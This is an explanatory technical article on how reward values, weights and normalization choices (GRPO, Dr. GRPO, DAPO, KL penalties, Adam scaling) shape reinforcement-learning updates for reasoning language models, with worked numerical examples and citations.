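# Setting reward magnitudes, weights and normalization in reinforcement learning for reasoning models

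## How a reward number turns into a change in the model

AI developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before giving a final answer. The model attempts the same problem several times, a program checks the attempts, and each attempt receives a number called its reward. Training then adjusts the model so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely.

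Developers decide whether a wrong answer receives a reward of 0 or −1, whether code that passes half its tests gets any reward, and how much tidy formatting counts relative to a correct answer. The effects of these choices are hard to predict because several steps of arithmetic stand between the reward and the model's parameters, and some of those steps rescale or cancel the values the developer chose.

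A well-known public example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual first stage in which a model imitates worked examples. During training, the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. At each training step, the model answered 32 problems 16 times each.

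A response is one complete answer, including its reasoning text. The responses to the same problem in one training step form a group of size G, which was 16 here. The verifier is the program that decides whether a final answer is correct. For mathematics, DeepSeek's verifier compared the final answer with a reference answer and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a verifier can run the code against test cases. The pass rate, p, is the share of a group that the verifier accepts.

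### The policy gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it picked gives the probability of the whole response, $\pi_\theta(o \mid q)$, where $q$ is the problem, $o$ the response and $\theta$ the model's parameters. Training aims to raise the average reward, $\sum_o \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,R(o)$. The reward of a given response does not depend on $\theta$, so differentiating touches only the probability. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the derivative becomes an average over sampled responses:

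$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(o)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model as a chooser of actions. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid q)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make this response more likely, and the reward multiplies it. A reward of 2 contributes twice as much to the gradient as a reward of 1, and a reward of 0 contributes nothing. A negative reward reverses the direction, which makes the response less likely.

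The verifier doesn't need to be differentiable, so even something as crude as a string comparison can provide the reward. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the same multiplier applies to every token, including those in a false start within a response that ends up correct.

### Why subtracting a baseline is harmless

With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong responses have no effect on the update in the formula above, and a correct response gets the same weight whether the model solves the problem almost every time or almost never. Algorithms therefore subtract from the reward a baseline $b$, an estimate of the model's average reward on that problem, and multiply the gradient by the difference, called the advantage. A positive advantage makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

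The subtraction leaves the expected gradient where it was:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla \log \pi\,\big] = b\sum_o \pi\,\nabla \log \pi = b\sum_o \nabla \pi = b\,\nabla \sum_o \pi = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Probabilities add up to one whatever the parameters are, so a push of equal strength on every response cancels on average. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, write out the same argument token by token. The proof requires that $b$ not depend on the response or token being scored, though it may depend on the problem and, in the token version, on the text so far.

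Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the gradient estimate less noisy. Suppose a toy model has two possible answers and gives the right one with probability 0.25. The gradient of the sampled answer's log-probability with respect to the right answer's logit (its score before the probabilities are computed) is 0.75 when the model samples the right answer and −0.25 when it samples the wrong one. Without a baseline, a sample contributes 0.75 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.1875. With a baseline of 0.25, a right answer contributes 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 and a wrong one contributes (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.0625. The average is still 0.1875, but the variance of a single sample falls from about 0.105 to 0.047. Wrong answers now also contribute to the update, because lowering the probability of the wrong answer raises that of the right one.

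Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the usual algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, gets the baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts future reward from a partial response. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), an earlier paper from DeepSeek, argues that this network is a drawback because it is typically about as large as the model being trained and has to learn from a score that usually arrives only at the last token. The paper replaces PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. The later *DeepSeek-R1* adds that long reasoning makes future reward even harder to predict from a partial response, because the model may later revise or contradict its early steps.

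PPO's main drawback is the resources it needs, more than the quality of its results. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that on a competition mathematics benchmark, PPO performed considerably worse than GRPO with a common default setting of the advantage estimator, but nearly as well after tuning.

A group's mean includes the response being compared with it, which breaks the condition in the proof. Liu and colleagues show that this only scales the update by a constant factor. Multiplying the update by G/(G−1), where G is the group size, gives exactly the same result as comparing each response with the mean of the others. At G = 16 the uncorrected update is 15/16 of that size, and adjusting the learning rate can make up the difference.

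### The GRPO advantage, worked through

GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group of four responses earns rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, which leaves differences of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. Their squares add up to 0.75; dividing by four gives a variance of 0.1875, and the square root of that is 0.433. The advantages are

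- 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73 for the correct response,
- −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58 for each of the three wrong ones.

The advantages always sum to zero, so the one correct response gets a strong push up and the three wrong ones share an equal total push down. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would have been 0.75 and −0.25, which have the same three-to-one ratio. The division therefore changes only the overall strength of the push within a group, but between groups it changes how much weight easy and hard problems get. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* describes three leading algorithms as different treatments of the standard deviation.

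The calculation above and the worked examples that follow use the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by G. Some software divides by G − 1 instead. For the group 1, 0, 0, 0, that gives a standard deviation of 0.5 and advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. A Hugging Face training course gives a standard deviation of 0.53 for a group of eight responses with four correct, where the population formula gives 0.5. For a fixed group size, dividing by G − 1 reduces every advantage by the same proportion, about 13% at G = 4 and 3% at G = 16, so the difference matters mostly to someone trying to reproduce a published number.

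If all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula divides zero by zero. Implementations commonly add a small constant to the denominator, so every advantage in such a group is zero. *AgentMath* (2025) does this for a model that learns to use tools in mathematics.

### The objective around the advantage

The full GRPO objective, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, wraps the advantage in three further pieces. It is easiest to read in two lines:

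$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_G}{G}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta D_{i,t}\big)$$

$$C_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the contribution of response $i$, $|o_i|$ is its number of tokens, and $C_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for token $t$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current model's probability for token $t$ divided by the model's probability for it when it wrote the response. $D_{i,t}$ measures the distance from a reference model. At the moment of sampling, the ratio is 1 and its gradient equals $\nabla \log \pi$, so the gradient of $L_i$ is again the policy gradient with $A_i$ as the multiplier, apart from the averaging and the $\beta$ term.

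**Ratio clipping.** Sampling long responses takes a lot of compute, so developers like to take several update steps on the same batch. After the first step, the responses no longer come from the current model. The ratio corrects for that mismatch, and the clip limits the correction. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced the clip in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* after finding that repeated steps on the same samples often led to destructively large updates. They tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training averaged 0.82 with a clip range of ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither a clip nor a penalty, though the average was negative only because of a very bad score on one task. The result explains why the clip exists, but it is weak evidence about the best ε for a language model because the tests used tiny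 networks that controlled robot joints.

With ε = 0.2, a token stops receiving a push once its probability has grown by 20% if the advantage is positive, or dropped by 20% if the advantage is negative. If the ratio has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula keeps the gradient nonzero so that the update can correct it. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) cautions that clipping limits the incentive to move further, but the ratio can still end up outside the range. Only the sign of the advantage determines which edge of the clip applies, so a bigger reward strengthens the push inside the range without widening the range.

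Published clipping ranges differ a great deal. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper edge to 1.28 because an edge of 1.2 gives training an incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 only to 0.012, which leaves little room for unusual ideas to become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* reports ε = 10 for its first training stage. Taken literally, that puts the upper edge at 11 and the lower edge at −9, which a ratio of probabilities can never reach. The paper prints its objective with one ratio for the whole response, which may partly explain the large value, since a product of thousands of token ratios varies far more than any one of them. However, the paper's own comment on the setting is about low values cutting off the gradient for many tokens. Clipping had no effect in *DeepSeekMath*, because the model took a single step per batch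 and the ratio never left 1. Hugging Face's training library TRL also takes a single step per batch by default, and the *TRL documentation* points out that the clipped objective then reduces to the plain one.

The factor $1/|o_i|$ averages over the tokens of each response before the responses are averaged, so every response has the same total weight regardless of its length. In the example above, if the correct response has 500 tokens, each token has a weight of 1.73 / (4 × 500), or about 0.0009. If it has 1,000 tokens, each has half that weight, which affects how long responses become over training.

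**The KL penalty.** KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Here it compares the model in training with a frozen reference model, often the starting point, and the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. GRPO estimates it at each token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

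which is zero when the two models agree on the token and positive otherwise. In the gradient, as *DeepSeekMath* derives it for the first step on a batch, the penalty simply joins the advantage. The multiplier on each token becomes

$$A_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

With that paper's β of 0.04, a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model gets a correction of −0.02, compared with an advantage of 1.73. A token that has become ten times less likely gets +0.36, which is no longer small. With the β of 0.001 used in *DeepSeek-R1*, the two corrections are −0.0005 and +0.009. A fixed β therefore has a larger relative effect when the advantages are small.

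PPO as usually applied to language models subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at every token. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead, so the advantage is computed only from the scores that the developer assigned. *DeepSeek-R1* gives another reason for the change: a penalty summed over tokens may implicitly discourage long responses.

Reasoning models may not need the penalty at all. It made sense when the reward came from a neural network trained to imitate human judgments, because such a network is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule that compares answers doesn't have this weakness, so they drop the penalty. *DAPO* also drops it, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it started. *AgentMath* drops it too, and according to Hugging Face, the penalty's coefficient β is 0 by default in TRL. DeepSeek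 kept a weak penalty but replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point over a run of 10,400 steps.

### The numbers to choose

The clip range and β control how far training can move the model. Which behaviors training reinforces depends on five other choices, most of which are settings in current software.

- Score levels: what a correct, a wrong and a partly correct response earn. DeepSeek used 1 and 0 for mathematics, and *DAPO* used 1 and −1.
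- Weights on secondary rewards, meaning any term other than correctness, such as format or language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's developers added accuracy and format with equal weight. Unsloth's *Advanced RL Documentation*, the manual of a library for training models, lists one weight per reward, each 1.0 unless the user changes it.
- Penalties, above all for responses that run into the length limit. The deduction in *DAPO* grows from 0 to 1 over the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 20,480.
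- The normalizer. Unsloth offers division by the standard deviation of the group, by that of the whole batch, or no division at all. The training framework verl has an on-off switch for the group version, which verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* tells users to turn off if they want the method of Liu and colleagues.
- Token averaging: dividing by each response's own length, by the total number of tokens in the group, or by a constant.

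## Which changes to the reward numbers have any effect

*DAPO* scores a wrong answer −1, while Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' variant of GRPO, scores it 0. Whether this difference matters depends on how each method normalizes rewards. Both subtract the group's mean, but DAPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does (group-std normalization). Dr. GRPO skips that division, which gives a mean-only advantage.

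### Adding a constant, or multiplying by one

Suppose a developer replaces every reward $r$ in a group with $ar + b$, where $a$ is positive. The mean becomes $a \cdot \text{mean} + b$, so each response's distance from the mean becomes

$$(ar_i + b) - (a\,\text{mean} + b) = a\,(r_i - \text{mean})$$

If every reward $r$ is changed to $ar + b$, with $a > 0$, subtracting the mean removes $b$. The standard deviation is multiplied by $a$, so dividing by it removes $a$ as well. An advantage that only subtracts the mean keeps the factor $a$.

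Here are four ways of scoring a group with one correct response and three wrong ones:

| Correct / wrong reward | Mean-only advantages | Group-std advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 0 / −1 | 0.75 and −0.25 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 1 / −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.73 and −0.58 |
| 1 / −5 | 4.5 and −1.5 | 1.73 and −0.58 |

The scores of Dr. GRPO and DAPO are therefore interchangeable under group-std normalization. Under a mean-only advantage, DAPO's scores give exactly twice the advantages.

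Only a reward's distance from the group's mean counts, so a negative reward does not in itself discourage a response. Where correct answers earn +1, a developer who wants to discourage guessing might lower the reward for a wrong answer from −1 to −5. This has no effect under group-std normalization. Under a mean-only advantage, it triples the size of the advantage for both wrong and correct responses.

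The same holds for any two reward levels. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the gap between the levels cancels and the advantages are

$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Neither expression contains a reward value. *TRiMS* (2026), a paper on shortening reasoning, points out that the squared advantages in such a group always add up to the group size G. When a group has only two responses, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes. The better response gets +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the margin.

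Adding a constant $b$ to the rewards leaves the advantages unchanged only if $b$ is the same for every response in the group. A bonus that only some responses earn is a new reward term and changes the advantages. Different problems can have different constants because each group has its own mean. But if the software subtracts the mean of the whole batch, different constants change the advantages, since all responses to a problem with generally higher rewards then get positive advantages.

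One published experiment seems to contradict the algebra. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on mathematics problems. One of their normalizers subtracts the mean of the whole batch and divides by its standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0, this normalizer often led to collapse, but with 1 and −1 it worked much better. Yet that change applies the same $a = 2$ and $b = -1$ to every reward in the batch, so the normalizer should cancel it too. The paper's explanation is that the reward scale changes the standard deviation and therefore the strength of the normalization, but the numerator grows by the same factor.

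The cause must lie outside the printed formula. It could be chance variation between runs or some part of the code that doesn't scale with the reward. The result is therefore a weak reason to prefer −1 over 0. In the same experiments, group-level normalization worked under both reward settings, as expected from the algebra.

### What the optimizer absorbs

Doubling a mean-only advantage doubles every gradient, leaving aside any KL penalty. Plain gradient descent would then take steps twice as long. The effect is much smaller with Adam or its variant AdamW (*DAPO* uses AdamW), the usual optimizers for reasoning models.

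Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter: $m$, of the gradient, and $v$, of the squared gradient. It moves the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling all gradients doubles both $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, so the ratio stays the same. *Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on training with low-precision numbers, credits this property to Adam's inventors, Kingma and Ba, and builds on it to show that a constant factor leaves the whole course of training unchanged when $\epsilon$ is zero. Doubling the rewards is therefore not a substitute for doubling the learning rate. Adam likewise absorbs the factor G/(G−1) between Dr. GRPO's advantage and the leave-one-out version, a factor that the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also derives.

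In practice $\epsilon$ is not zero. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024) gives a typical value of about $10^{-8}$. With that value, doubling a steady gradient of $10^{-6}$ lengthens the step by about half a percent. Doubling a gradient of $10^{-8}$ lengthens it by a third, because $\epsilon$ starts out as half of the denominator. The same paper cites a finding that gradient norms approach $10^{-8}$ in models with 1.2 billion parameters. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) lowered $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-15}$ and got a better result for a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a high learning rate. Neither paper studied reinforcement learning, so they do not show how often gradients get small enough for $\epsilon$ to matter in reasoning runs.

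The factor also has to stay constant over time. If a developer doubles the rewards in the middle of a run, $m$ adjusts within a few dozen steps at common settings, but $v$ can take a thousand or more. In the meantime, updates are nearly twice as large.

Many training programs also clip the gradient norm before Adam uses the gradient. (This is separate from GRPO's ratio clipping.) If the norm, which is the gradient's length, exceeds a threshold, the program scales the gradient down to that threshold. Larger rewards therefore change nothing when every batch is already above the threshold, but they change the balance between batches when only some are. For example, with a threshold of 1, two batches with gradient norms of 0.4 and 0.8 pass unchanged. Doubling the rewards raises the norms to 0.8 and 1.6, and clipping cuts the second to 1, so the second batch counts 1.25 times as much as the first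 instead of twice as much.

Older advice treats the reward scale as critical, which was true for the algorithms of the time. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that reward scaling more than doubled PPO's average reward on three simulated walking and hopping robots. The paper hypothesizes that rewards have to match the initial scale of PPO's value model. This reason does not apply to GRPO and Dr. GRPO, because they have no value model.

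### Different scales in the same batch

An optimizer can absorb a factor that applies to everything. It cannot absorb one that applies to only part of a batch.

A batch might mix programming problems, scored from 0 to 1, with tool-use problems, scored from −3 to 3. If half the responses in each group earn the top score and half the bottom one, subtracting only the group mean gives advantages of ±0.5 for programming and ±3 for tool use. If the two tasks are otherwise alike, tool use accounts for six sevenths of the total weight in the policy update.

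Adam rescales the sum of the two tasks' gradients for each parameter, so it can't rescale one task's gradient separately except in parameters that only that task affects. In a language model, the two tasks probably share most parameters. Gradient-norm clipping shrinks both gradients by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch, about 2.15 here (measured around each group's own mean), gives ±0.23 and ±1.40, which is still a ratio of six.

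Dividing by each group's own standard deviation gives ±1 for both tasks. The other remedy is to put the rewards on a common scale beforehand. *Manifold Bandits* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing training problems, recommends it for language models whenever reward magnitudes differ across tasks or datasets:

$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

This turns −3 into 0 and 3 into 1. It gives the tasks the same possible range, but a task may use only a small part of that range. If tool-use responses score only 1 or 2, their rescaled rewards differ by just 0.17, and with a mean-only advantage the programming problems now dominate.

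A drawback of group-std normalization is that it scales each problem by a different factor, which changes how much easy and hard problems count. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) interpret this factor in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* as a step size adapted to each problem.

### Reward against the KL penalty

Doubling the rewards without changing the KL penalty makes the penalty relatively weaker. Adam cannot undo this, because it rescales the combined gradient of the two.

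The clearest case is *Kimi k1.5* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its training proceeds in iterations, each of which looks for the model $\pi_\theta$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the model at the start of the iteration, $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. With doubled rewards the objective is $2\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}$, which equals $2\,(\mathbb{E}[r] - \tfrac{\tau}{2}\mathrm{KL})$. The factor of 2 doesn't change which model maximizes the objective, so doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\tau$.

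The exact solution depends on the reward only through $r/\tau$:

$$\pi^*(o \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(o \mid q)\; e^{\,r/\tau}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model solves a problem 25% of the time and $\tau$ is 1. The odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of $e$, or 2.72, which takes the solution to 48%. With rewards of 2 and 0, or with $\tau = 0.5$, the factor is 7.39 and the solution reaches 71%. Rewards of 1 and −1 also give 71%, because the gap between them is 2 and the shift disappears into $Z$.

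Training approaches this solution through samples. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

$$r - \tau \log Z = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{start}}}$$

Kimi's developers put the current model in place of $\pi^*$ and minimize the squared difference between the two sides. They found that the group's mean reward works well as a stand-in for $\tau \log Z$. The two agree when $\tau$ is large: for the model with a 25% success rate, $\tau \log Z$ is 0.357 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.260 at $\tau = 10$, while the mean reward is 0.25 on average. The multiplier on each response's log-probability gradient then becomes

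$$r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{start}}}$$

This is a mean-only advantage with an opposing term that grows as the response's probability moves away from its starting value. For the correct response in the group 1, 0, 0, 0 with $\tau = 1$, the two cancel when the response has become $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1, times as likely. Doubling the rewards or halving $\tau$ raises that to 4.5 times. The two changes differ only by an overall factor of two in the gradient, which Adam cancels. Because the developers replace $\pi_{\text{start}}$ and reset the optimizer at every iteration, $\tau$ limits how far the model moves in one iteration but not how far it moves in total.

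The same trade-off arises whenever a mean-only advantage is combined with a KL penalty. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) multiplies its mean-only advantages by 6 to keep them about as large as normalized ones. It trains with Adam and a KL coefficient of 0.001. Adam cancels much of the scaling, so a good part of the remaining effect is probably that the KL penalty becomes one sixth as strong relative to the policy-gradient term, as if the coefficient had been lowered to 0.00017.

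Under group-std normalization, the reward scale has no influence on this balance, and the KL coefficient is the only way to adjust it.

### Three levels or more

With two reward levels, shifting and rescaling can turn any pair of values into any other. A third level adds one quantity that these operations can't change, which is the relative position of the middle level between the bottom and the top.

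Suppose a group has two wrong responses that each earn 0, one correct response that earns 1, and one partly correct response. If the partly correct response earns 0, the rewards are the familiar 0, 0, 0, 1. If it earns 0.5, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.415.

| Response | Advantage with middle level 0 | Advantage with middle level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (two responses) | −0.58 | −0.90 |
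| Partly correct | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| Correct | +1.73 | +1.51 |

The update now makes the partly correct response more likely instead of less likely. The upward push on the correct response gets weaker, and the downward push on the wrong ones gets stronger. Rewards of −1, 0 and 1 or of 0, 5 and 10 would give the same right-hand column, because their middle reward is also halfway between the lowest and the highest.

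Training makes the partly correct response more likely if its reward exceeds the average reward of the others in its group. Here that average is one third, so a reward of 0.5 makes the response more likely. If the others were one wrong and two correct responses, their average would be two thirds, and the same 0.5 would make it less likely.

Adding a second reward term to correctness also creates extra reward levels, and then it matters whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1. *DAPO* scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers −1, and deducts up to 1 for length. A correct response with the full deduction earns 0, which is still better than the −1 of a short wrong one. If wrong answers scored 0, the two would tie. To switch from −1/1 to 0/1 without any effect, a developer also has to halve every other reward term.

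### Small differences become large ones

Group-std normalization removes the scale of the rewards, so a tiny difference in reward can produce the same advantages as a large one. If two responses earn 0.500 and two earn 0.501, the standard deviation is 0.0005 and the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for two wrong and two correct responses.

Graded scores can produce groups whose rewards differ only slightly, which verifiers that return only 1 or 0 cannot do. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, in which language models grade much of the writing, compares the rewards 0, 0.5, 1 with 0.45, 0.5, 0.55. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns both groups into −1.22, 0 and 1.22, although the differences in the second may be little more than grading noise. In a side experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the version that didn't divide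 by the standard deviation improved faster and reached a higher peak. That was a single diagnostic comparison, with a different grader from the main experiments.

Dividing by the standard deviation stretches a small reward difference only when no larger difference exists in the group. In a group with rewards 1, 0.001, 0 and 0, the correct response raises the standard deviation to about 0.43, so the extra 0.001 adds only about 0.002 to the advantage. Without a correct response, the 0.001 is the only difference, and small secondary rewards can dominate a group's advantages in this way. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that this happened even after cutting such a reward's coefficient tenfold.

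What finally stops the stretching is the small constant that implementations add to the standard deviation. Wang's software uses $10^{-6}$. For a group split evenly between two reward values, the size of the advantages depends on the gap between the values as follows:

| Gap between the two rewards | Advantage, constant $10^{-6}$ | Advantage, constant $10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.00 | ±1.00 |
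| 0.001 | ±1.00 | ±0.83 |
| 0.00001 | ±0.83 | ±0.05 |
| 0.000001 | ±0.33 | ±0.005 |

With a constant of $10^{-6}$, the advantages halve only when the reward gap shrinks to about two millionths. A constant of 0.01 would halve them at a gap of 0.02, but would reduce them by only 2% in a group evenly split between right and wrong answers.

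## Dividing by the spread of rewards within a group

When a verifier returns only 1 or 0, a group's standard deviation depends entirely on its pass rate, so dividing by the standard deviation changes the weight that easy and hard problems get in training. Liu and colleagues consider this a flaw, while Ge and colleagues defend it as a sensible way to set step sizes. At the group sizes developers commonly use, the effect is smaller than formulas for large groups predict.

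### From pass rate to advantage

If a share $p$ of a group is correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, the mean reward is $p$. A correct response lies $1-p$ above the mean and a wrong one lies $p$ below it, so the variance is

$$p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Dividing each distance by the square root of the variance gives the earlier formulas, $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a correct response and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one.

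The advantages for a group of eight, with and without the division, are as follows. "Total" is the sum of the absolute values of the eight advantages.

| Pass rate | Mean-only: correct / wrong | Total | Group-std: correct / wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.875 / −0.125 | 1.75 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 4 | 1 / −1 | 8 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 / −0.875 | 1.75 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 5.29 |

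The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage with or without the division, but dividing doubles the advantages at a pass rate of 1/2 and triples them at 1/8 and 7/8.

### What training maximizes with the division

In a very large group, $p$ matches the model's actual probability of solving the problem. The mean-only update then follows $\nabla p$ on average, so training climbs the average pass rate over all problems. Ge and colleagues write the normalized update as the same gradient divided by the standard deviation:

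$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

The equality holds because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. With the division, training therefore climbs the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

This function rises from 0 at $p = 0$ to π at $p = 1$, steeply near both ends and most slowly in the middle. Going from 50% to 51% adds 0.020, while going from 1% to 2% adds 0.083, about four times as much. Going from 98% to 99% also adds 0.083, so the boost is as large for problems the model almost always solves as for those it almost never solves.

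Both objectives reach their maximum when the model solves everything. They differ when improving on one problem makes the model worse at another. Suppose an update raises the pass rate on one problem from 1% to 2% and lowers it on another from 50% to 47%. The average pass rate falls by one percentage point, but the arcsine objective rises, because it gains 0.083 on the first problem and loses 0.060 on the second.

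### The difficulty bias

Liu and colleagues call this reweighting a question-level difficulty bias. When a problem is too easy or too hard, almost all of its rewards are 1 or almost all are 0, so their standard deviation is low and dividing by it raises the problem's weight. They acknowledge that normalizing advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but note that developers usually compute the statistics over a whole batch, which treats all problems alike.

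The criticism is correct relative to the mean-only objective, but medium-difficulty problems still get larger updates than very easy or very hard ones. The total advantage in a group is $2Gp(1-p)$ without the division and $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with it, and both are largest at a pass rate of 1/2. But the division does narrow the gap. In the table above, a group with one correct response has 44% of the total of a half-solved group without the division and 66% with it.

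Whether "bias" is the right word also depends on the goal. A developer who wants the highest average pass rate has no reason to weight problems this way. One who cares more about rare successes on hard problems might welcome the extra weight on those problems, but the division gives the same boost to problems the model almost always solves.

The training experiment in the Dr. GRPO paper cannot settle the matter, because it removes the division by response length at the same time.

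### Small groups limit the effect

The arcsine formula assumes very large groups, and with small groups it badly overstates the boost for hard problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the formula gives that problem five times the weight of one it solves half the time. But 92% of groups of eight will contain no correct response, and those groups contribute nothing.

The exact weight follows from a short calculation. Let $p$ now be the model's true probability of solving the problem and $\hat p$ the share of correct responses in one group. The log-probability gradient of a correct response is $\nabla p / p$ on average, and that of a wrong response is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. Multiplying these by the advantages and averaging over the group gives

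$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}}{p(1-p)}\;\nabla p$$

The last step is to average the square root over all possible groups. The table shows the weight of an improvement in pass rate, relative to the same improvement on a problem the model solves half the time. Without the division, every entry would be 1.

| Chance of solving the problem | G = 8 | G = 16 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
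| 12.5% or 87.5% | 1.22 | 1.39 | 1.51 |
| 1% or 99% | 1.41 | 1.93 | 5.03 |

The difficulty bias therefore grows with the group size. A developer who moves from 8 responses per problem to 64 also changes how much hard problems count, unless the advantage is computed by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the spread.

### The defence: an adaptive step size

Ge and colleagues start from the standard fact that gradient methods need shorter steps where a function curves more sharply, because a long step can overshoot. They prove that the curvature of a problem's pass rate $p$ is at most proportional to $p(1-p)$. The curvature must therefore be small when the pass rate is near 0% or 100%, so those problems can take longer steps than a half-solved problem, where the curvature can be large.

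That bound, which would suggest dividing by the variance, holds only at the current parameters, and a step moves the model away from them. Ge and colleagues show that within a neighborhood of the current parameters, the curvature stays below a multiple of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The matching step length is proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

From this they derive limits on how slowly training can converge. The division multiplies the limit by $C$, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation averaged over problems and steps. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so $C$ is at most 1.25. The division gives a better limit when $C$ is below 1, which happens when the average standard deviation is under 0.4. A single problem has a standard deviation of 0.4 when its pass rate is 20% or 80%. In the experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter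 model, $C$ ended at 0.28 on easy problems and 0.45 on hard ones. However, a smaller worst-case limit does not prove that training is faster, and $C$ was already below 1 during an early phase in which the methods performed the same.

The proof makes strong assumptions:

- The model is a simple one in which fixed features determine the probabilities.
- Every problem has exactly one correct response.
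- Training uses exact gradients and plain gradient ascent.
- Different problems have orthogonal features, so a step on one problem has no effect on another.

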